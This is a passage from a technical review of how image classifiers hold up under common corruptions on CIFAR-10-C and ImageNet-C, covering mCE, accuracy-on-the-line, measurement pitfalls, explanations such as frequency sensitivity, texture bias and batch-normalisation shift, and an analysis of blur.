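| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 0.24 |

The error rose from 17.8% to 43.0% on contrast, a ratio of 2.4, and from 10.0% to 28.1% on fog, a ratio of 2.8. The mean of all 15 ratios is 0.98, but it would be 0.73 without contrast and fog.

Accuracy fell by about 25 points on contrast and rose by about 25 on shot noise, so the two changes cancel in the average accuracy. They don't cancel in the mCE, because the ratio for contrast is 1.42 above 1 and the ratio for shot noise is only 0.76 below it. No improvement can lower a ratio by more than 1, but a loss of accuracy can raise it by much more. The ratio rises fastest on distortions where the reference network's error is small.

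Average accuracy is the right score for someone who expects equal numbers of images with each distortion and considers every error equally bad. The mCE gives more weight to new failures on distortions that used to be easy. Neither score is much use to someone whose images are only blurred or pixelated, because the rows for those distortions are more relevant.

The mCE can also vary a lot between repetitions of an experiment. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had earlier tested the same network design with the same strength of training noise on the same 15 types. Noise training raised their average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, a similar gain. But their ordinary network scored 92.2% on contrast, ten points more than Yin's, and this smaller reference error raises the ratio for contrast to 5.3. The mCE calculated from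 their accuracies is 1.25, which would mean that noise training made the network 25% worse.

### Whether clean accuracy predicts distorted accuracy

There is strong evidence that the networks with the best clean accuracy also do best on new ordinary photographs. For distorted images, the evidence varies by type of distortion, so a separate test on distorted images is still useful.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, studied the simplest case, new photographs without any distortion. They built a second test set of about 2,000 images from the same web collection as CIFAR-10. To match the original, they used the same search keywords in the same proportions and removed near-duplicates. They then tested 30 models, whose accuracy on the original test set ran from about 80% to 97%. Every model did worse on the new images, by 4 to 10 points.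 A line described the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.62\times\text{original accuracy}-65.5$$

For a WRN-28-10 with 95.9% accuracy on the original test set, the line gives 89.8% on the new one, and the measured accuracy was 89.7%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. Each point gained on the original set corresponded to about 1.6 points on the new one, which is good evidence that the progress was real despite years of tuning on the same test images.

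This kind of line gives a baseline for judging a training method. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the distance from it effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed set, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach on the changed set. A model whose acc₂ equals β has an effective robustness of zero.

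In one example, one model's accuracy drops from 80% on clean images to 75% on distorted ones, while another's drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the distorted images, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to one, which comparing only the final accuracies would not show.

Effective robustness has the same weakness as the gap, since a method can raise it while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ that the method causes and is unrelated to relative mCE. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. In one of their tests, on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

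Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Most methods designed for robustness gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources, and accuracy on artificial distortions predicted accuracy on such photographs at most weakly. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but not all. A high score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on photographs from a new camera or a new collection.

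#### Fog follows a line and Gaussian noise does not

A straight line can't fit the full range of accuracies. For example, Recht's formula would give a model with 40% accuracy a negative score on the new images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, solved this by rescaling both axes with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the last few percentage points before 100% are spread further apart.

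Researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and used R² to measure how closely each set of results followed a straight line. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relation.

| Test images for CIFAR-10 models | R² |
|---|---|
| New photographs (the test set of Recht and colleagues) | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C brightness | 0.940 |
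| Gaussian noise, equal in all directions | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise shaped like the variation in CIFAR-10 | 0.93 |

Training for longer, using more of the training images or changing the settings moved models along the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under fog, but not away from it. Under plain Gaussian noise, clean and distorted accuracy had hardly any linear relationship.

Miller and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a linear classifier separates two classes, each a cloud of points. If a distortion multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, it multiplies the accuracy of every linear classifier by α/γ on the probit scale, so all the classifiers lie on one line.

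Plain noise breaks this rule because it varies equally in every direction, while natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. The accuracy a classifier loses then depends on which directions it relies on, and two classifiers with equal clean accuracy may rely on different ones. The last two rows of the table support this explanation, since noise that varied in the same pattern as the images restored the linear relationship between clean and distorted accuracy.

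In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), Kim, Sun and colleagues found that networks with about 92% to 95% clean accuracy ranged from 10% to 50% accuracy under CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to the distorted images during the test without using their labels, could restore the linear relationship between clean and distorted accuracy. With one such method, TENT, R² rose from 0.39 to 1.0. However, most CIFAR-10-C results describe networks that stay fixed during the test.

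Networks with equal clean accuracy can also differ in accuracy on distorted images because of the augmentation used in training. In Yin's experiment, the noise-trained network and the one with the high-pass filter both score about 94% on clean images. On distorted images, the noise-trained network averages 82.9% and the other 67.5%. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between augmentations, even where it is a good measure of the effect of longer training or more data.

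Results from ImageNet may not apply to small images. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy under many distortions follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. An early version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), also reports that robustness on 32 by 32 images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

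#### Later tests

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (features that carry no information about the class) can make models with higher standard accuracy do worse on changed data.

Recent work often examines each distortion separately. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does this for 3,000 vision transformer designs on ImageNet-C. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, so it does not depend on how the axes are scaled.

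*STAMP* (2026) predicts distorted accuracy using a score that requires no images from the new source, instead of using clean accuracy. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-C is 0.905 overall, where 1 would mean an identical order. For single distortions it ranges from 0.756 on contrast to 0.929 on brightness, and it is about 0.89 on all three types of noise. These strong correlations suggest that a measurement made before the test can predict distorted accuracy, even under noise. However, they come from ImageNet-C, so they don't show that the score would work on CIFAR-10-C, where distorted accuracy is less closely linked to clean accuracy.

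### Severity 5, single training runs and JPEG files

Some mistakes in measurement are large enough to change the conclusion of an experiment.

The noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues averages 58.9% accuracy on images with distorted contrast. Its accuracy falls from 90.5% at severity 1, the mildest setting, to 19.4% at severity 5, the strongest, where the ordinary network still reaches 85.7%. The average hides the size of this drop, and severity 1 alone would show a loss of only four points.

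A method can also lower accuracy only on mild distortions. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested three methods of test-time adaptation, which raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 points. TENT raised it by 25 points at severity 5 but only four at severity 1. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of distortion type and severity. These were all mild changes, such as slight fog or brightness, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

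Some researchers leave out severity 5, as *SwordBench* (2026) does for ImageNet-C because the damage often obscures the object. That can be a good reason, but the omission makes the average look better. It would raise the average of Guha Majumdar and Saha's unadapted network from 73.5% to 77.7%. Leaving out severity 5 would be a mistake for CIFAR-10-C's blur and pixelation, because even their strongest settings are fairly mild.

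**Reporting one training run.** Two networks of the same design, trained the same way, end up with different errors because they start from different random weights. The results for ordinary networks in Ford and Yin differ by eight points on shot noise (59.3% and 67.7%) and by almost six on glass blur (51.1% and 56.8%). Random variation in training or differences in the code may explain these gaps.

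Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur by six points in Yin's experiment but lowered it by one point in Ford's, so either result alone would be a poor reason to use or avoid noise training against blur.

A large test set doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. With 10,000 photographs, an accuracy of 77% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, but that margin covers only the choice of photographs. The 75 distorted copies of the test set use the same photographs, so they don't amount to 750,000 independent tests. It is better to train each version several times, for example five, and report the mean and spread for every distortion of interest.

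**Saving test images as JPEG.** The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and JPEG compression slightly alters an image. Ford and colleagues compared these files with images that they distorted in memory and never saved. They tested an Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, trained with Gaussian noise. At the strongest Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% on the images in memory and 10% on the JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two.

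Compression also changed the apparent effect of the training. The figures are average accuracies over the five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary Inception v3 | Noise-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog, in memory | 59.9 | 54.0 |
| Fog, JPEG files | 52.4 | 52.3 |

When the distortions are applied in memory, training on noise raises accuracy on noisy images by 27 points and lowers it on foggy images by six. On the JPEG files, the gain is less than four points and the loss disappears, so someone who tested only on the files would underestimate both the benefit and the harm.

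CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store pixel values without compression. The risk returns when an experimenter makes new test images, for instance with stronger blur than the benchmark includes. Keeping those images in memory or saving them in a lossless format such as PNG avoids it.

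## Finding out why accuracy falls

A score shows how much accuracy a network loses under a distortion but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a network fails on blurred photographs because it relies on detail that blur removes, it needs different training. But if blur only pushes the values inside the network out of their usual range, a correction without retraining may be enough.

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and there are two kinds of evidence for them. Correlational studies compare many networks and find that those with a certain property, such as a preference for shapes, also cope better with distortions. But the same training method may have produced both the property and the robustness. Intervention studies change the suspected cause and measure the effect on accuracy, which is stronger evidence if nothing else changes at the same time.

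| Proposed cause | Intervention | Effect on distorted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on fine detail | Filter the images, or train with noise | Rises on noise, falls on fog and contrast |
| Reliance on texture instead of shape | Train on outline drawings | No consistent gain |
| Shifted statistics inside the network | Recompute them on distorted images | Usually rises by 5 to 12 points |
| Early layers that lose robustness during training | Freeze or rewind those layers | Rises by 3 to 4 points |

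The experiments on fine detail and on internal statistics include tests on CIFAR-10-C. The experiments on texture and on early layers use larger ImageNet photographs, so they are weaker evidence about 32-pixel images.

### Fine detail and spatial frequency

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of smooth waves of light and dark bands, each with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. Wide bands have a low spatial frequency and make up the broad layout of the picture, while narrow bands have a high frequency and make up edges and fine detail. The inverse transform turns this description back into exactly the original image. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies before this step, and a high-pass filter removes the low ones.

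Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 test image from its distorted copy and calculated which frequencies had changed. Gaussian noise changes all frequencies equally, but photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so the noise is largest relative to the photograph in the high ones. Many blurs change mainly the high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast affect mainly the low ones.

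To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues drew a Fourier heat map:

1. Choose one frequency and make the matching wave pattern U, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.
2. Add the pattern to a test image X at a fixed strength v, with a random sign r of +1 or −1 for each colour:
$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U$$
3. Do this for 1,000 test images and record the network's error.
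4. Repeat for every other frequency, then plot the errors as a grid of colours with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

For CIFAR-10 the strength was 4, which is a typical change of 0.125 per pixel when spread over 1,024 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 image has only 514 different frequencies, because opposite points in the grid describe the same wave. The map therefore takes about half a million classifications, fewer than one run through CIFAR-10-C.

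The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise and adversarial training both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. A test with random noise confined to one band showed the same pattern. The ordinary network had less than half the error of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better when it contained only high frequencies.

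#### Detail that people can hardly see

High frequencies are useful for classification, which may be why networks learn to depend on them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 50% with only high frequencies left, although people could hardly see anything in those photographs until the researchers amplified them. It was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which reduced the photographs to blobs of colour.

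These networks had trained on filtered images, so the experiment shows that fine detail contains information about the class, but not that an ordinary network can classify by fine detail alone. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested that on 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 design but different training. Even the best of them recognised only 9% of high-pass images on average. Ordinary networks evidently need the low frequencies too, but a disturbance in the high ones is enough to cause errors.

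#### Filters as an intervention

The two CIFAR-10 networks that Yin and colleagues trained behind a fixed filter are a more direct test. The table gives their average accuracies on four distortions.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

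The low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise and lowered it on fog and contrast, as the frequency account predicts. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on all four corruptions, but by much more on noise than on fog.

However, a low-pass filter both forces the network to learn from broad patterns and removes part of the noise before the network receives the image. The results are therefore good evidence about which distortions a filter helps with, but weaker evidence about why an ordinary network fails.

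For a more general comparison, Yin and colleagues calculated what share of each distortion's energy is in the high frequencies. If C(X) is the distorted image and H a high-pass filter, the share is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

The larger this share was for a distortion, the more noise training, adversarial training or the low-pass filter tended to improve accuracy on it. This is a correlation across 15 distortions, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

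#### The fog-noise experiment

Frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues added "fog noise" to the training images, which is random noise in which each frequency has the same typical strength as in the benchmark's fog. This low-frequency noise should have helped against fog if only frequency mattered, but accuracy on fog fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | Ordinary network | Trained with fog noise |
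|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

The heat map shows that the training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but this did not improve its accuracy on foggy pictures.

Yin and colleagues suspect that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry most of a photograph's content. A network can lose some fine detail but still needs the broad layout of the scene. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches real fog only in the strength of each frequency. Real fog lightens the picture and lowers its contrast, while random noise darkens as often as it lightens. Because two distortions with the same spectrum can look quite different, a matching spectrum is a poor basis for choosing an augmentation against fog.

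#### Frequency preferences in 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper measured each network's accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images as a fraction of its clean accuracy, and compared these relative accuracies with its robustness. Their robustness score averages results on two benchmarks of artificial distortions and a set of unusually hard photographs. Across all 48 networks, the score had no meaningful correlation with relative accuracy on low-pass images. It correlated positively with relative accuracy on high-pass images, the opposite of what the frequency account would suggest.

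Among the networks in the collection, those that did better on low-pass images were moderately more robust if they had not been adversarially trained, but less robust if they had. A preference for low frequencies is therefore a poor goal in itself. The interventions support the narrower claim that making a network less sensitive to high frequencies helps against distortions that mainly alter high frequencies.

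### Texture and shape

Texture is the surface pattern of an object, such as fur or scales. A network that recognises cats by their fur would fail when noise or blur obscured it, even if the cat's outline remained clear.

*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely on shape or texture, using 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for a ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

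Texture alone may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of an object. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs.

They then removed the useful texture by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Training on these stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. Training on stylised and ordinary images together also lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 distortions. However, the network trained only on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one on pictures blurred with a low-pass filter, while the jointly trained network improved on three of ImageNet-C's blurs.

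Geirhos and colleagues concluded that relying on shape makes a network robust. But stylised training also exposes the network to a much greater variety of colours and surfaces, and that variety alone could have produced the gain.

#### A test without conflicting images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the texture bias exists. In the images with conflicting shape and texture, the texture also covered the background, which gave networks more of it to use, and it often included recognisable pieces of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

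Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and several networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The figures give the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

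| Change to the photograph | People | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Nine pieces shuffled | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 |
| 36 pieces shuffled | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 |
| No colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 |

Shuffling 36 pieces of the image reduced accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network relies mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. But by their measurements, the filter removed only about half of the texture, and the network still lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost almost none.

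The method also does little to explain why distortions cause errors, because smoothing a photograph is itself a distortion. Accuracy may drop because the network relied on the texture, or only because it had not been trained on smoothed photographs.

#### Augmentation changes the texture bias

The bias toward texture is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks learned to classify the images by shape about as easily as by texture. The researchers then trained ResNet-50s on ordinary ImageNet photographs with different augmentations and measured their shape bias.

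The figure was 19.5% with the usual random crops and 28.4% with centre crops. A random crop can contain as little as 8% of an ImageNet photograph, which often cuts off the object's outline. The default crops for CIFAR-10 keep at least 77% of the image, so they may have little or no such effect.

Adding Gaussian noise to random crops raised the shape bias to 30.7%. Adding colour changes instead raised it to 25.8%, and adding blur raised it to 25.2%. Cutout barely changed it (21.4%). Combining noise, blur and colour changes with larger crops, stronger settings and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

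#### More shape bias without more robustness

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether a stronger shape bias makes networks robust. They increased the shape bias in several ways, including training on edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings without texture.

The experiment used 20 ImageNet classes and an 18-layer ResNet. Every version except the ordinary network was trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All versions reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain their different results on distorted images. The middle columns count answers on 100 conflicting images.

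| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Average distorted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but average accuracy on distorted images fell by almost three points. The most robust network gave 22 shape answers, the fewest of any network except the ordinary one. Every network trained with stylised images was more robust than the two trained without them.

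Mummadi and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to the variety of styles and treat shape bias as a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Their study is the best evidence against the texture explanation because it separates shape bias from the variety that stylised training adds. Texture may still matter for particular distortions.

Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and robustness to distortions among their networks without adversarial training. Across all 48 networks, those with more shape bias tended to have lower clean accuracy.

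### Shifted statistics inside the network

Most modern convolutional networks, including the ResNet-18 and the Wide ResNet, contain steps called batch normalisation that keep internal values in a steady range. For each map that a layer produces, the step subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

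During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. During testing, the network uses fixed averages from the training set, so that its output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

Those averages describe clean images. Suppose that a map of sharp edges has a standard deviation of 2 on clean photographs, and that blur weakens the edges and reduces the standard deviation to 1. The network still divides by 2, so the next layer receives values with half their usual spread. Such errors in many maps could lead to a wrong answer even if the pattern in each map were still recognisable.

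#### Recomputing the averages

This explanation is easy to test. The experimenter runs a batch of distorted images through the network, replaces the stored μ and σ with those of the batch, and measures accuracy again. Replacing these values requires no labels and changes no weights.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed a ResNet-50's batch normalization statistics on the corrupted images, which raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 ready-made networks they tried improved. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same correction and also reported good results on shifted data.

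A small batch gives unreliable averages. With batch statistics alone, the ResNet-50 needed about eight images to do better than with its stored ones, and it gained little beyond 32. Schneider and colleagues therefore also blended the two:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

They blended the variances in the same way. n is the number of distorted images, and N sets how much weight the training averages keep. With N = 16, even a single distorted image improved the mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%.

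The correction works only if the images in a batch share a distortion. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all distortions and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one set of averages could not fit them all. The correction also didn't help a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, perhaps because such varied training had already removed most of the shift.

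#### How much of the gap it explains

Shifted means and variances seem to explain less than half of the loss in Schneider and colleagues' figures, although the researchers write that these shifts can explain most of it. The ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.1% on clean photographs and 36.9 points lower on ImageNet-C. Recomputing the means and variances recovers 11.5 of those points, just under a third.

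The share may be larger on CIFAR-10-C. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recomputed the batch normalization statistics from only 32 images in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Average accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.3% for a ResNet-18 and from 78.4% to 86.8% for a WRN-28-10. If the WRN-28-10 had a clean accuracy of about 96%, as is usual for this design, the correction recovered almost half of the accuracy it had lost to corruption.

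The averages conceal large differences between distortions. These results are for a small 20-layer ResNet at severity 3.

| Distortion | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 |
| Glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| Defocus blur | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 |
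| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 |

Shifted statistics are an important cause of errors under Gaussian noise, but not the only one, since a network trained on that noise reached 87.6% accuracy. Correcting the statistics made no difference for defocus blur at this severity.

The losses on brightness and JPEG compression probably come from the small batch. The stored statistics already suited those images fairly well, so replacing them with a rough estimate from 32 images lowered accuracy. Schneider and colleagues found that on clean ImageNet photographs, recomputed statistics matched the accuracy of stored ones only when the batch was large.

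Benz and colleagues also corrected one part of the network at a time. For the ResNet-18, correcting only the first third raised average accuracy to 83.1%, nearly as high as correcting the whole network did, while correcting only the last third lowered it slightly. The WRN-28-10 gained most from correcting its middle third. In both networks, correcting the last layers helped least, which suggests that the shift starts early and that most of the shift in later layers comes from earlier ones.

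#### Networks without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation does not itself cause the loss. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which calculates statistics for each image separately. Its mCE was 72.4%, better than the 76.7% of the uncorrected network with batch normalisation but much worse than the 62.2% that network reached after correction. They believe that the internal values shift in group-normalised networks too, but in a way that is harder to correct.

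Mummadi and colleagues took a network with group normalisation, fixed all its filters, and retrained only the scales and shifts (γ and β) on one distortion at a time. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. These gains show that filters learned from clean photographs still extract useful information from distorted ones, and that much of the accuracy loss comes from how the network weights that information. Unlike recomputing averages, this retraining requires labelled, distorted images.

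### Robustness that appears early in training

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer the most recent explanation. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, they argue that a network's first layers become robust early in training and lose this robustness later, as the network fits the clean images more closely.

Their first evidence is a correlation over time. They compared a ResNet-18's internal values for clean images with those for distorted copies at different points in training. In the first layers, the values were most similar early in training and then became less so. The deeper layers showed no such decline. This pattern is consistent with fading robustness, but similar internal values don't guarantee correct answers.

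They then tested two interventions, freezing and rewinding, while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 passes. Freezing stopped updates to the first layers early in training while the rest continued to learn. Rewinding let all layers train for a while, then returned the first layers to their earlier weights and continued with very small updates to them. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with rewinding.

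The effect of freezing varied widely between network designs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it lowered the mCE of a 50-layer Wide ResNet from 88.3% to 72.6% and its clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. The mCE of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, fell by just three points. When training already included AugMix, a mixture of random image changes, freezing lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C only from 71.7% to 70.8%.

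These experiments are good evidence that limiting the training of early layers can help, but weaker evidence that it helps by preserving something the network had learned. Yang and colleagues varied when they froze the first layers, from pass 0 to pass 40. Every choice beat ordinary training, and freezing earlier was slightly better. In their algorithm, freezing at pass 0 leaves the first layers with their random starting weights, so those layers have not yet learned anything to preserve.

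A simpler explanation is that early layers fit the fine detail of clean photographs too closely when their training is unrestricted, and that any restriction reduces this. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could compare layers frozen at random weights with layers frozen after a few passes through the training data, over several training runs. A test on CIFAR-10 would take little compute and would also show whether the effect exists in 32-pixel images, which Yang and colleagues did not study.

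## Blur: what it removes and which training helps

Blur weakens fine detail and leaves broad shapes almost intact. How much accuracy a network loses depends partly on how much detail the blur removes, which can be calculated with a formula for Gaussian blur, and partly on how much the network relies on that detail, which training can change.

### What a Gaussian blur lets through

Take a pattern of light and dark bands with a spatial frequency of f cycles per pixel. After a Gaussian blur of width σ, the share of its contrast that survives is

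$$T(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

At f = 0.25 the pattern repeats every four pixels. With σ = 1 the exponent is −2π² × 0.0625, or −1.23, so 29% of the contrast remains. At f = 0.5 each band is one pixel wide, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, and only 0.7% of the contrast remains.

| Pattern repeats every | Cycles across a CIFAR image | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 2 | 93% | 73% | 50% |
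| 8 pixels | 4 | 73% | 29% | 6% |
| 4 pixels | 8 | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 2 pixels | 16 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Doubling σ weakens a pattern in the image as much as doubling the pattern's frequency would. A blur of σ = 1, the strongest in CIFAR-10-C, removes most of the texture of a cat's fur but little of the cat's outline, while σ = 3 leaves only the largest patches of light and dark.

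Software could in principle undo the blur by amplifying whatever survives, but image files round each colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255. At σ = 2, a pattern that repeats every four pixels and spans the whole range would shrink to a difference of less than two steps, and rounding would destroy much of what remained.

Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the contrast at 0.187/σ cycles per pixel. For σ = 1 on a CIFAR image, this is six cycles across the image. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, give almost the same limit for σ = 8 on a 224-pixel photograph, and write that this much blur impairs human recognition but does not abolish it.

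The formula is less accurate for very narrow blurs, because software samples the bell curve only at whole pixels. At σ = 1, this changes the share for the finest pattern from 0.7% to 1.4%, which hardly matters. At σ = 0.4, the mildest setting in CIFAR-10-C, the formula gives 45%, but the true figure is about 84%.

### Types of blur

The five blurs in CIFAR-10-C remove different detail:

- Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns equally in every direction.
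- Defocus blur averages over a disc, because an out-of-focus point of light takes the shape of the lens opening. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, varies the radius of the disc with severity. A disc of radius r erases patterns near 0.61/r cycles per pixel completely, but lets some finer ones through with light and dark swapped.
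- Motion blur averages along the path of a moving camera or object. Bands that run parallel to a straight path survive, and bands that cross it fade.
- Zoom blur averages copies of the picture enlarged by different amounts, so the edges of the picture blur more than the centre.
- Glass blur applies a Gaussian blur and also moves pixels to nearby positions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for models that control robots, sets its strength by the width of the blur, the distance the pixels move and the number of repetitions.

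Glass blur behaves more like noise than other types of blur do, because it shuffles pixels, which adds fine detail that was not in the photograph. A method that works on glass blur may therefore do little for an out-of-focus picture.

Real lenses also produce other shapes of blur. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) covers some that are familiar in optics research but less common in computer vision.

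### Five networks on the blurs of CIFAR-10-C

The experiment by Yin and colleagues lets us compare training methods that didn't deliberately use blur. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. It leaves out their network with a high-pass filter, which did at least eight points worse than the ordinary network on every type of blur.

| Test images | Flips and crops | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment | Low-pass filter |
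|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 92.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 87.7 |
| Average of the five blurs | 75.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

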